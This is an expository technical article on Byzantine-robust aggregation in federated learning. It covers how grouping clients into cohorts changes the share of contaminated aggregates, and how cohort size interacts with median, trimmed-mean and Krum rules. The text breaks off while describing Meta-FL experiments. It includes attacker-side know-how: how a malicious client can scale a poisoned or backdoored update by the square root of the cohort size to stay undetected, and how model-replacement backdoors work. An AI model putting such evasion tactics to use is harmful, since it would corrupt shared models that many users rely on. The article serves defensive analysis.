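# Grouping clients in federated learning: how cohort aggregates change the share of adversarial inputs a server sees

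## What does the server see when clients are grouped?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. Clients such as phones, hospitals or banks each train a copy of the model on their own data, and a central server combines the results. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the name and the standard procedure in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had in mind tasks such as predicting the next word on a phone keyboard, where the most useful training data is text that people would rather not upload.

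### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. In each round, the server picks a random subset of the clients and sends them the current model's parameters, which are a long list of numbers. Each selected client trains the model on its own data and sends back an update, which is the difference between its new parameters and the ones it received. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to clients with more data, and adds the average to the model. The subset can be a tiny fraction of the clients. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives 10,000 clients out of ten million as a realistic round.

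Let $n$ be the number of clients whose updates enter a round and $f$ the number of those that are malicious. The client-level fraction is $\delta = f/n$.

Nothing in the procedure checks an update, and a single bad one is enough to ruin the average. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this in two lines. Suppose the server computes any fixed weighted sum of the updates, $F = \sum_i \lambda_i u_i$, with no weight equal to zero. A malicious client that wants the result to be some vector $U$ sends

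$$u_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i u_i\Big),$$

and the server's output is exactly $U$. Take a model with one parameter and nine clients. Eight honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. The ninth wants the average to be −5, so it sends 9 × (−5) − 8 = −53. The model then moves five times as far as it should, in the wrong direction.

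The attacker in this proof knows what everyone else sent. The field usually assumes that malicious clients may send anything, see the honest updates and the server's rule, and work together, while the server follows the protocol and does not know which clients are malicious. The literature calls such clients Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for machines that may behave in any way. Recent papers such as *ProDiGy* (2025) and *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) keep this assumption. It is deliberately pessimistic, and some papers relax it. *Meta Federated Learning* (Aramoon, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the attacker full control of its own clients but no view of the honest ones. Such an attacker can't produce a chosen $U$ exactly, but it can still shift a plain average by a large amount by sending a very large update.

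### Rules that survive a minority of bad inputs

The standard defence is to replace the average with a robust aggregation rule, which limits the effect of a minority of arbitrary inputs. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed two simple rules in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. Both treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median outputs the middle value, while the trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest fraction $\beta$ of the values and averages the rest. The −53 among the nine updates above has almost no effect on either rule, since the median is 1.0 and trimming one value from each end gives a mean of about 0.97.

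The geometric median treats each update as a point in space and finds the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. (Minimising total *squared* distance would give the ordinary average.) Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, outputs the received update with the smallest sum of squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours. It counts only near neighbours to guard against collusion. If the score counted distances to every update, all the attackers but one could send remote vectors that shift the centre of the whole set, and the last attacker could send an update at that centre and have it selected. All four rules remain in use, Krum mostly in a variant that averages several selected updates, and *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) includes them in a software library for testing defences.

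A rule's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of arbitrary inputs that can make its output arbitrarily wrong. For the average of $n$ inputs, it is $1/n$. The trimmed mean fails once the attackers outnumber the values it drops from each end. Both kinds of median hold until the attackers make up half of the inputs. Krum's guarantee requires $2f + 2 < n$, where $f$ is the number of attackers, so its limit is slightly below half. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) contains an adjusted version that works for any $f < n/2$.

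No aggregation rule can reliably withstand adversaries who control half or more of its inputs. If half of the inputs cluster around one value and half around another, the server cannot tell from the values which cluster is honest.

Below the breakdown point, the output is still only approximately right. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) defines a good rule as one whose expected squared error is at most $c\,\delta\rho^2$, where $c$ is a constant, $\delta$ is the share of bad inputs, and $\rho^2$ bounds the expected squared distance between two honest inputs. Grouping changes both the share of bad inputs and the spread of the honest ones, often in opposite directions.

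### Honest clients disagree too

Honest updates differ because people's data differ (heterogeneity). This is a problem for robust rules, which treat updates far from the rest as suspect. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, give a small example in which an odd number of clients hold the values +1 and −1 alternately. The mean is close to 0, but Krum and both medians output +1 or −1.

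They found the same failure in a trained model. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits with 20 clients, none malicious, on a dataset in which some digits were much rarer than others. When all clients drew on similar data, the accuracy of Krum and the two medians was within about one percentage point of plain averaging. When the clients' data differed, averaging still reached 98.8% accuracy, while Krum fell to 89.9%, the geometric median to 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median to 80.4%. The models trained with these robust rules had in effect learned only the two or three most common digits.

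Heterogeneity also lowers the theoretical limit. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, measured it on gradients, the vectors that show how a client's error changes as the parameters change. They assumed that the honest gradients' average squared distance from their own mean is at most $G^2 + B^2\lVert\text{mean gradient}\rVert^2$. Under that assumption no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error once

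$$\delta \ge \frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

The threshold is the familiar one half when $B = 0$, one third when $B = 1$, and one sixth when $B = 2$. The proof compares a situation where the last $f$ clients are malicious with one where the first $f$ are. The server receives the same messages in both, but the honest clients' best model differs, so any output is wrong in at least one of them. A larger $B$ allows the two best models to lie further apart, and beyond the threshold the gap has no limit.

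These results concern attacks that degrade the model as a whole, which *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) classes as untargeted. A backdoor attacker instead wants the model to work normally except on inputs that carry a chosen trigger, so a defence that preserves ordinary accuracy may still let the backdoor in. In one of Aramoon and colleagues' experiments, the trigger was a white square in the corner of a traffic-sign photograph, and the goal was to make the model read an 80 mph speed limit as 50. Karimireddy and colleagues explicitly leave backdoors aside, and evidence about one kind of attack may not hold for the other.

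### Hiding the updates

An update can reveal private data even if the data stays on the phone. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that a next-word model commonly has at least one parameter per vocabulary word whose gradient is non-zero only if the user typed that word. Anyone who reads the update can therefore list the words the user typed.

Secure aggregation is their remedy. Each pair of clients agrees on a random vector, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. With three clients and random vectors $p$, $q$ and $r$, the server receives

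$$u_1 + p + q, \qquad u_2 - p + r, \qquad u_3 - q - r.$$

The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, as on a clock face, so each message on its own looks like random noise. When the server adds the messages, the masks cancel and leave $u_1 + u_2 + u_3$, which is all it learns about the individual updates. Further steps keep the protocol working when up to a third of the clients drop out partway.

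The same masking hides malicious updates, and *CQSA* (2026) still lists this as a limit on detecting Byzantine behaviour. Computing a median requires sorting values, and Krum compares pairs of updates, but the server can't do either with only a sum. Cryptographic methods can in principle compute such functions on hidden inputs, but they are efficient mainly for linear operations like addition.

*Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) offers a partial workaround. It approximates the geometric median through a short series of secure averages, which takes about three times as much communication. The method requires every client, including the corrupted ones, to follow the aggregation steps faithfully, so it does not cover a fully malicious client.

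### Where groups come from

In some systems, the server groups updates even though it could inspect each one. This method is called bucketing, and Karimireddy and colleagues proposed it for heterogeneous data. The server shuffles the $n$ updates, splits them into $g = n/m$ groups of $m$, averages each group and applies a robust rule to the $g$ averages. Averages over mixed groups are more alike than single updates, which helps the robust rule.

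Under secure aggregation, the server learns only sums of updates, so it needs sums from several groups to have anything to compare. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering* (Velicheti, Xia and Koyejo, 2021) assigns clients to random clusters, runs secure aggregation inside each cluster and applies a robust rule to the cluster averages. Meta-FL, a system by Aramoon and colleagues, has the same structure. The group size $m$ also affects privacy. At $m = 1$ the server sees every client's update, and at $m = n$ it gets a single sum and has nothing to compare it with.

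Groups can also follow from the shape of the network. In *Client-Edge-Cloud Hierarchical Federated Learning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) place edge servers, for instance at mobile base stations, between the clients and a central cloud server. Each edge server averages its own clients' models, typically several times, before the cloud averages the edge servers' results. The purpose is to reduce slow, resource-intensive communication with the cloud, not to improve robustness. A client's location determines its group, so attackers are not shuffled among groups. Unlike the cloud, each edge server receives its clients' individual models.

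In much of the literature, a "cohort" is the full set of clients that the server selects for a round. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (Charles, Garrett and colleagues, 2021) uses the word this way, so its "large cohorts" are rounds with many participants. Aramoon and colleagues use it for that full set when they describe ordinary federated learning, but for each of several smaller groups when they describe Meta-FL. From here on, "cohort" means a smaller group of clients whose updates are combined before the server's final aggregation. The combined vector is the cohort aggregate, and a cohort with at least one malicious member is contaminated.

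### Nine clients in three cohorts

Now put the nine clients from the earlier example into three cohorts of three.

| Cohort | Updates inside it | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.9 |
| B | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.1 |
| C | 0.9, 1.1, −53 | −17 |

If the server takes a plain average of the three aggregates, it gets −5, the same as without grouping. If it takes the median, it gets 0.9, close to the honest average of 1.0, so the defence works in this case.

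The margin, however, is much smaller. Grouping has raised the share of bad inputs from one in nine (11%) to one in three (33%). The second figure is the cohort-level fraction, which is the number of contaminated cohorts divided by the number of all cohorts. A median of nine single updates withstands four malicious clients, but a median of three aggregates withstands only one contaminated cohort. A second attacker in cohort A or B would therefore defeat it with only 22% of the clients malicious, though a second attacker in cohort C, which is already contaminated, would not change the count. Krum has no guarantee even against the single attacker, because it needs at least five inputs to tolerate one bad one. If the server discards the −17, it also discards the 0.9 and the 1.1 that two honest clients contributed to it.

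## How many cohort aggregates do the attackers reach?

In the nine-client example, a single attacker contaminated one cohort of three. With several attackers, the number of contaminated cohorts depends on how the attackers are distributed among them. Suppose the $n$ clients are split into $g = n/m$ disjoint cohorts of size $m$ and $f$ of the clients are malicious. Let $K$ be the number of contaminated cohorts.

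### Best, worst and random placement

The server is luckiest when the attackers crowd together. $K$ cohorts have room for $Km$ clients, so all the attackers fit into them only if $Km \ge f$. The smallest possible count is therefore

$$K_{\min} = \lceil f/m \rceil .$$

Dividing $Km \ge f$ by $n$ gives $K/g \ge f/n$. The fraction of cohort aggregates that attackers reach is therefore at least the fraction of clients that are attackers, however the server assigns clients to cohorts.

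The worst case puts every attacker in a different cohort. Each one then contaminates one cohort, and the count cannot exceed the number of cohorts:

$$K_{\max} = \min(f, g), \qquad \frac{K_{\max}}{g} = \min(\delta m,\, 1).$$

Karimireddy and colleagues and *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantines* (2022) use this bound to prove that at least a fraction $1-\delta m$ of the buckets stays clean. The bound holds only if cohorts do not overlap. *CARVY-FL* (2026) describes designs that assign a client to several groups, where one attacker can reach all of its groups.

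Random assignment falls between the two extremes. Picture the server filling one cohort seat by seat. The first member is honest with probability $(n-f)/n$, the second with probability $(n-f-1)/(n-1)$, and so on for $m$ seats. Multiplying these terms gives the chance that the cohort is clean, so

$$P(\text{contaminated}) = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-f}{m}}{\binom{n}{m}} \approx 1-(1-\delta)^m .$$

The expected number of contaminated cohorts is $g$ times this probability. (The cohorts are not independent of one another, but expected values add up regardless.)

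The exact expression is a special case of the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the chance of finding $i$ attackers in a random draw of $m$ clients:

$$P(i) = \frac{\binom{f}{i}\binom{n-f}{m-i}}{\binom{n}{m}}.$$

*Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) uses this formula for the clients that happen to take part in a round. It recommends the exact version for finite populations and the simpler approximation for building intuition when the sample is small relative to the population. The approximation slightly understates contamination because it assumes the same chance of picking an attacker on every draw, when each honest client drawn slightly raises the attackers' share of the remaining pool.

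All three cases fit one identity. Let $a = f/K$ be the average number of attackers in a contaminated cohort. Then

$$\frac{K}{g} = \frac{f/a}{n/m} = \delta\,\frac{m}{a}.$$

Grouping divides the number of inputs by $m$ and the number of bad inputs by $a$, so the share of bad inputs is multiplied by $m/a$. In the best case, $a$ equals $m$ (if $m$ divides $f$) and the share does not change. In the worst case, $a$ is 1 (if there are at least $f$ cohorts) and the share grows by a factor of $m$.

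### One hundred clients, ten of them malicious

The table gives the number of contaminated cohorts for $n = 100$ and $f = 10$, with their share of all cohorts in brackets.

| Clients per cohort ($m$) | Cohorts ($g$) | Best case | Random assignment, expected | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 (10%) | 10 (10%) | 10 (10%) |
| 2 | 50 | 5 (10%) | 9.5 (19%) | 10 (20%) |
| 5 | 20 | 2 (10%) | 8.3 (42%) | 10 (50%) |
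| 10 | 10 | 1 (10%) | 6.7 (67%) | 10 (100%) |

Under random assignment, larger cohorts reduce the number of adversarial inputs the server sees but raise their share of the total. Going from single updates to cohorts of ten cuts the adversarial inputs from 10 to 6.7 on average and the total from 100 to 10, so the share rises from 10% to 67%. The limits of robust aggregation rules are defined by this share, so a drop in the number of adversarial inputs doesn't show that the server is within them.

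The random column stays close to the worst case for small cohorts, because two attackers seldom land in the same cohort by chance. At $m = 5$ a contaminated cohort holds 1.2 attackers on average, and at $m = 10$ it holds 1.5. The two columns get closer as attackers become rarer, since $1-(1-\delta)^m$ is nearly $\delta m$ when $\delta m$ is small. For example, ten attackers among 10,000 clients in cohorts of five contaminate 9.98 of the 2,000 cohorts on average, compared with 10 in the worst case. Random assignment gives the server almost no benefit here, but the server has little need for it because only 0.5% of its inputs are contaminated.

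Contaminated cohorts also contain honest clients. At $m = 5$, the 8.3 contaminated cohorts have about 42 members, of whom only ten are malicious. A server that discarded exactly those aggregates would lose the contributions of about 32 of its 90 honest clients. At $m = 10$, it would lose those of 57.

### How large can a cohort be?

A median over cohorts has no guarantee once half of its inputs are contaminated. To be safe under every possible assignment, the server needs $K_{\max} < g/2$. That means $f < n/(2m)$, or

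$$m < \frac{1}{2\delta}.$$

With 10% of clients malicious, the largest safe cohort has four members. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives the limit as $\lfloor n/(2f) \rfloor$, which allows five when $n = 100$ and $f = 10$. But the table shows that with cohorts of five, ten of the twenty are contaminated, which leaves no clean majority. The two limits differ only when $2f$ divides $n$, but experiments often use round numbers like these.

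The same condition appears in an older statistical method, the median-of-means, which dates from the 1980s. It groups data points into "blocks", much as bucketing groups client updates into buckets, and takes the median of the block averages. *Generalization Bounds in the Presence of Outliers* (2020) recommends at least twice as many blocks as outliers, because the average of a block containing an outlier is unpredictable. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (de Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) requires strictly more than twice as many.

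Their proof also shows what happens below the limit. Changing $f$ data points changes at most $f$ block averages, and this can move the median by at most $f$ places in the sorted list of averages that honest behaviour would have produced. Applied to the 100 clients, ten attackers can move the median of the single updates from the 50th place to somewhere between the 40th and the 60th. In cohorts of four there are 25 averages, and the same ten attackers can move it from the 13th place to anywhere between the 3rd and the 23rd. The output stays within the range of honest averages, so the rule has not broken down, but the attackers can choose almost any point in that range. (The averages also lie closer together than single updates do, which limits the damage.)

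A cohort size just inside the limit is therefore a poor choice. In de Juan and Mazuelas's bound for data with finite variance, the constant grows roughly as $(\tfrac12 - s)^{-3/2}$, where $s$ is the worst-case share of contaminated blocks. Raising $s$ from 40% to 48% multiplies the constant by about eleven.

The worst case is unlikely if the server shuffles the clients, so one could ask only for a clean majority on average. This requires

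$$(1-\delta)^m > \tfrac12, \qquad\text{or}\qquad m < \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-\delta)} \approx \frac{0.69}{\delta},$$

which allows cohorts almost 40% larger than the worst-case rule does. Brunet-Saumard, Genetay and Saumard (2020), in *K-bMOM*, derived this condition for a variant of the median-of-means that draws its blocks with replacement. Such a procedure can draw as many blocks as it likes, and with enough of them the share of contaminated blocks settles at its expected value. For a fixed block size the breakdown point then tends to $1 - 2^{-1/m}$, or about $0.69/m$, compared with $0.5/m$ for disjoint blocks.

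A server that splits its clients once has only $n/m$ cohorts, and luck matters more. Brunet-Saumard and colleagues bound the probability of losing the clean majority by

$$\exp\!\big(-2g\,((1-\delta)^m - \tfrac12)^2\big)$$

for independently drawn blocks. With $\delta = 10\%$ and $m = 5$ the bound is below one in ten million for 1,000 blocks, but for 20 blocks it is 0.72, which is no assurance at all. Splitting 100 clients into 20 disjoint cohorts does better than this bound suggests. Even so, all ten attackers land in different cohorts in about 10% of random assignments, and half of the aggregates are then contaminated.

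The next table gives the largest cohort under each criterion. It includes Krum, but Karimireddy and colleagues prove a guarantee for Krum after bucketing only when fewer than a quarter of the buckets are contaminated. That limit comes from their method of proof. Krum selects its output based on the data, so a bound on the typical distance between two honest averages does not cover the one it selects. The obvious fix would add a factor as large as the number of buckets, so they accepted a stricter limit on contamination instead.

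| Malicious clients ($\delta$) | Median, every assignment | Median, clean majority expected | Krum, every assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 10% | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 1% | 49 | 68 | 24 |

With 20% of clients malicious, Krum's guarantee no longer holds if clients are grouped. The figures for the expected majority use the approximate formula, so they assume many clients. They also leave almost no margin, since the expected share of contaminated cohorts is 49% at 20% malicious clients and $m = 3$.

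### More clients, same fraction

The share of contaminated aggregates depends almost entirely on the ratio of $f$ to $n$, so a larger system is barely safer if the same fraction of its clients is malicious. With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, and cohorts of five, 41.6% of aggregates are contaminated on average. With 1,000 clients, 100 of them malicious, and the same cohort size, the average is 82 of 200 aggregates, or 41.0%. In the worst case, exactly half are contaminated in both systems.

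With more clients, the share of cohorts that contain an attacker varies less from draw to draw. The chance that every attacker lands in a different cohort is one in ten with 100 clients and about one in ninety billion with 1,000. A large system can therefore rely on the expected share, while a small one has to plan for the worst case. If the expected share is above one half, the lower variation hurts the server, because a draw that brings the share below one half also becomes unlikely.

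Adding honest clients without adding attackers lowers the share of cohorts that contain an attacker. Ten attackers among 1,000 clients contaminate about 5% of cohorts of five. But adding clients can also raise the share if the server keeps the number of cohorts fixed, because each cohort gets larger. Dividing 1,000 clients into twenty cohorts gives $m = 50$, and if 10% of clients are malicious, over 99% of cohorts contain an attacker.

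### Resetting the rule's tolerance

The trimmed mean and Krum each require a setting $\hat f$, the number of bad inputs to allow for, while a median has no setting to adjust. After grouping, $\hat f$ must refer to cohorts. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* that if a round brings more than $\hat f$ bad inputs, the attackers can control the output and no guarantee remains.

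With the same 100 clients in cohorts of five, the server receives twenty aggregates. Suppose it combines them with a trimmed mean that drops the $\hat f$ lowest and $\hat f$ highest values. If the operator keeps the old setting, $\hat f = 10$, the rule would drop all twenty values, so the mistake is obvious. Keeping the old percentage is more dangerous because the program runs without an error. It drops 10% of the twenty values, or two, from each end, while about eight aggregates are contaminated.

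Setting $\hat f$ to the expected count of eight is not enough either, since nine or ten cohorts are contaminated in 45% of random assignments. The largest usable setting is nine, which leaves only the two middle values and so turns the trimmed mean into a median. Even nine is too low in the one assignment in ten that puts every attacker in a different cohort. With cohorts of two, $\hat f = 10$ covers every assignment and still leaves 30 of the 50 values to average.

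How much does a wrong setting cost? Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, analysed both directions of error. If $\hat f$ is below the true number $f$, there are learning problems on which the error grows without limit, and the trimmed mean is one of the rules that can fail in this way. If $\hat f$ is at least $f$, training remains stable, but the smallest error that any rule can guarantee is proportional to

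$$\frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f}\; G^2,$$

where $G^2$ again bounds the differences between honest clients' gradients. Excess caution has a price too, and the price rises with heterogeneity.

They tested this by training an image classifier on ten classes with 16 clients and a trimmed mean. Four clients were malicious and sent random noise. Setting $\hat f$ one too low lowered accuracy far more than setting it three too high. On the most heterogeneous data, accuracy was 11% with $\hat f = 3$, close to random guessing, 55% with the correct setting of 4, and 44% with 7. On the most uniform data, the corresponding figures were 26%, 76% and 74%. With no attackers, raising $\hat f$ from 0 to 7 lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points on the most heterogeneous data and by about two on the most uniform.

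Grouping tightens this trade-off. When cohorts replace clients and $\hat f$ is set to the worst case of ten, the fraction in Chen and colleagues' formula is 10/80 for single updates, 10/30 for cohorts of two and 10/5 for cohorts of four. For cohorts of five, the denominator is zero. Averaging also shrinks $G^2$, but the fraction grows 16-fold from single updates to cohorts of four, and a fourfold drop in $G^2$ cannot offset that.

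There is one more source of error in the setting. So far $f$ has been the number of attackers in the round. A server that samples its clients from a larger population knows at most the population's share, and a round can draw more than that. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues give a sample size that is large enough to keep the attackers' share of every round below a chosen level $\tau$, with probability $p$ over $T$ rounds:

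$$n \ge \frac{\ln\!\big(T/(1-p)\big)}{D(\tau, \delta)}, \qquad D(\tau,\delta) = \tau \ln\frac{\tau}{\delta} + (1-\tau)\ln\frac{1-\tau}{1-\delta}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the malicious share of the population, and if the formula gives more clients than exist, the server must use them all. The paper does not cover cohorts, but the formula extends to them easily because a median over cohorts of $m$ is safe under every assignment while the malicious share of the round stays below $1/(2m)$. For a population with 10% malicious clients, 1,000 rounds and 99% confidence, the formula gives about 23 clients per round without grouping, 125 for cohorts of two and 3,550 for cohorts of four. The condition is sufficient, so these counts may be higher than necessary. Even so, cohorts of four do need many more clients, because the malicious share of a round must stay below 12.5%, which leaves very little room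 for chance variation above the population's 10%.

### Contaminated by how much?

The counts above class each aggregate as either clean or bad. This is right for an attacker who can send anything, like the one who sent −53 in the nine-client example. Many attackers are more limited, either because the system caps the size of updates or because they want to avoid notice. One such attacker among five clients does less harm than three would, though both cohorts count as bad. For 20 cohorts of five, the hypergeometric formula gives on average 11.7 clean cohorts, 6.8 with one attacker, 1.4 with two and 0.1 with three or more, so most contaminated aggregates come from cohorts with four honest clients and one attacker.

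An experiment by Velicheti and colleagues shows that the number of cohorts attackers reach can decide whether training converges. They trained an image classifier with 60 clients, 12 of them malicious, in random cohorts of three. The server applied a trimmed mean that removed two thirds of the 20 cohort averages, and training converged. They explained the convergence by dividing the rule's tolerance by the cohort size. Removing two thirds of 60 inputs means tolerating 40 malicious ones, and 40/3 is about 13, just above the 12 attackers.

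That arithmetic overstates how many bad averages a trimmed mean can withstand. Trimming equally from both ends removes only a third from each, so it can withstand about six bad averages out of 20. Twelve attackers in cohorts of three contaminate 9.9 cohorts on average and 12 at worst, so judging by the count alone, the defense might fail. It more likely succeeded because the malicious clients only trained on swapped labels, an attack Velicheti and colleagues call mild, and most of them shared a cohort with honest clients. When the cohorts grew larger, accuracy fell and training began to diverge, even though each attacker then made up a smaller part of its cohort's average.

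## Does averaging make a malicious update weaker or harder to detect?

Each update in a cohort of $m$ clients has a weight of $1/m$ in the cohort's average. That weakens an attacker only if something also limits the size of its update.

### With and without a size limit

If the size of a client's update is not limited, a malicious client can control its cohort's average just as it can control a plain average over a whole round. An attacker in a cohort with nine honest members can then make the average any value it could have sent alone, so the whole cohort counts as adversarial.

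The number range of a secure aggregation protocol doesn't limit how much one malicious client can change the sum. *CQSA* uses a quantum protocol for secure aggregation, in which clients encode each parameter as a rotation angle and the server measures only the sum of a cohort's angles. Honest clients keep every angle between $-\pi/m$ and $\pi/m$, so that the sum of $m$ angles fits into one full turn. But a malicious client can rotate by any angle, which is enough to move the sum anywhere on the circle. Ordinary secure aggregation has the same weakness because its arithmetic also wraps around.

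An effective limit has to act on each update before averaging. The server can clip updates by shrinking any vector longer than a chosen length $C$ to length $C$. The resilience proof in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* relies on clipping, which leaves honest updates unchanged if $C$ is above their usual length. With clipping, one attacker contributes at most $C/m$ to the average of a cohort of $m$ clients, and $k$ attackers in the same cohort contribute at most $kC/m$.

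Clipping limits a malicious update more when the server does it before averaging. In the nine-client example, cohort C has updates of 0.9, 1.1 and −53. With a clipping limit of 2, if the server clips first, −53 becomes −2 and the average is 0. If it averages first, it gets −17 and clips that to −2. The honest average is 1, so the attacker shifts the result by 1 in the first case and by 3 in the second. A server that receives only cohort sums can clip only after averaging, so one attacker can push the cohort's average all the way to the limit, whereas clipping first would hold the attacker's contribution to a third of the limit.

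### Signal and noise

Averaging also changes how much a malicious update stands out. Suppose each update is a single number and honest updates are independent, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. An attacker adds a shift $A$ to an otherwise honest update. A server that sees single updates finds this one $A/\sigma$ standard deviations from where it should be. In a cohort, the shift shrinks to $A/m$, while the standard deviation of honest averages shrinks only to $\sigma/\sqrt m$. The ratio is now

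$$\frac{A/m}{\sigma/\sqrt m} = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\cdot\frac{A}{\sigma}.$$

Averaging $m$ client updates divides a single attacker's shift by $m$ but divides independent noise by only $\sqrt m$. The shift is therefore harder to detect, because its size relative to the noise falls by a factor of $\sqrt m$. A shift of six standard deviations in one client's update becomes three in the average of a cohort of four and 1.2 in a cohort of 25.

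The server gains a little from comparing fewer inputs, because the most extreme honest input is then less extreme. If honest updates follow a normal distribution, the largest of 100 lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the largest of 25 about 2.0. The attacker's update was six standard deviations from the mean among 100 single updates, far outside the honest range, but the average containing it is only three standard deviations from the mean among 25 averages, much closer to the honest range.

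When $k$ attackers in one cohort push in the same direction, their shifts add up and the ratio becomes $kA/(\sigma\sqrt m)$, so grouping makes them harder to detect only if $k$ is below $\sqrt m$. In a cohort of four, two attackers are as easy to detect as each would be without grouping, and three are easier to detect.

So far the attacker has sent the same update with and without grouping. If nothing limits the update's size, the attacker can scale up the shift to compensate for the averaging. The table compares the attacker's options. The last column gives the effect on the final model if the server accepts the input and takes a plain average of everything it receives.

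| What the attacker does | Shift in its own update | Shift in the server's input | Standard deviations from honest inputs | Shift in the final average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grouping | $A$ | $A$ | $A/\sigma$ | $A/n$ |
| Cohorts, same update | $A$ | $A/m$ | $A/(\sigma\sqrt m)$ | $A/n$ |
| Cohorts, scaled by $\sqrt m$ | $\sqrt m\,A$ | $A/\sqrt m$ | $A/\sigma$ | $\sqrt m\,A/n$ |
| Cohorts, scaled by $m$ | $mA$ | $A$ | $\sqrt m\,A/\sigma$ | $mA/n$ |

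An attacker that scales its update by the cohort size $m$ can move its cohort's aggregate as far as it could have moved a single update, but it becomes $\sqrt m$ times easier to detect than it was without grouping. An attacker that wants to stay hidden does better to scale by $\sqrt m$. It is then exactly as easy to detect as it was without grouping, but it moves the final average $\sqrt m$ times as far, which is twice as far in cohorts of four.

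*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* includes an attack of this cautious kind, "A Little Is Enough", in its experiments. The malicious clients estimate the mean and standard deviation of each parameter across clients, then all send the mean plus a small multiple of the standard deviation. If each malicious client is in a separate cohort, they can raise that multiple by a factor of $\sqrt m$ at no extra risk of detection.

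The derivation depends on honest updates being independent. If clients in the same cohort have similar data, their updates are correlated and averaging removes less of the spread. For a correlation $r$ between any two members, the variance of the average is $\sigma^2(1+(m-1)r)/m$. With $m = 4$ and $r = 0.5$, the standard deviation falls only to $0.79\sigma$ instead of $0.5\sigma$, so the shift of six standard deviations becomes 1.9 standard deviations of the average instead of three.

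### An attack that has to scale up

A backdoor attacker that wants to replace the global model with its own in one round can't keep its update small, because it has to overpower every honest update at once. *SAFELearning* (2021), a secure aggregation design with random subgroups, puts the required amplification at $n/(\eta f)$ per attacker, where $n$ is the number of clients, $f$ is the number of attackers and $\eta$ is the server's learning rate. If $\eta = 1$, five attackers among 1,000 clients would each have to multiply their updates by 200. Averaging over a subgroup of 37 clients reduces that factor to about 5.4, but it also makes honest aggregates about six times less spread out than single updates, so the attack is very visible.

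The experiment used 1,000 simulated clients in 27 subgroups. The attackers tried to make an image classifier label certain cars, such as green ones, as birds. In each round, the server measured how far each subgroup's aggregate lay from the global model. If these distances varied much more than in recent rounds, it discarded the farthest subgroups until the variation was normal again. In most scenarios where the attack came near the end of training, the server detected it in every affected round, caught nearly all the attackers' subgroups and discarded no honest ones.

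Although the server can easily detect a scaled-up attack, training stalled when there were more attackers than subgroups, because the server then discarded most of what it received. That takes only 28 attackers, or 2.8% of the clients.

### Meta-FL

Aramoon and colleagues made the best-known argument that grouping helps detection. They asked whether a server can defend against backdoors while secure aggregation hides the clients' updates. In each round of their system, Meta-FL, the server selects $g$ random cohorts of $m$ clients, and the cohorts run secure aggregation separately and in parallel. The server combines the $g$ aggregates with a robust rule, multiplies the result by a learning rate and adds it to the model. Cohorts may share members if there are too few clients to fill them separately.

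Aramoon and colleagues claim three advantages for this design:

1. The server may inspect cohort aggregates, so an attacker has to keep its aggregate inconspicuous. With a single secure sum it could send anything without consequences.
2. Cohort aggregates vary less than single updates, which makes anomalies easier to spot.
3. Honest members compete with the attacker for control of the aggregate, so it is harder for the attacker to craft a value that evades the defence.

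The first is a real gain over a single sum, though not over a server that can inspect each update. For the second, they borrow the variance of a sample mean from survey statistics. If $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of parameter $j$ across the updates of all $P$ clients in the system, and a cohort is a random sample without replacement, then its aggregate has variance

$$\frac{\sigma_j^2}{m}\cdot\frac{P-m}{P-1}.$$

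The second factor corrects for the finite population and is zero when the cohort contains every client. With 300 clients and cohorts of five, the variance falls to 19.7% of its original value and the standard deviation to 44%.

The formula is correct, but it describes only the noise. The third advantage concerns the signal, because the honest members who compete with the attacker also dilute its update by a factor of $m$. Together, these effects make an unscaled attack harder to detect. Lower variance helps the server detect an attacker only if the attacker scales its update by a factor of more than $\sqrt m$.

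Aramoon and colleagues trained two image classifiers for their tests. One classified house-number digits from the SVHN dataset, split among 300 clients, and the other classified traffic signs from GTSRB, split among 150. Clients held different mixes of classes. The backdoor trigger was the white square from the speed-limit example, which covered about 9% of the image. On house numbers, the attackers aimed to make the model classify a 6 as a 1. In the "naive" attack, malicious clients trained on a mixture of clean and triggered images and sent the resulting updates. In "model replacement", they also multiplied their updates by a scaling factor.

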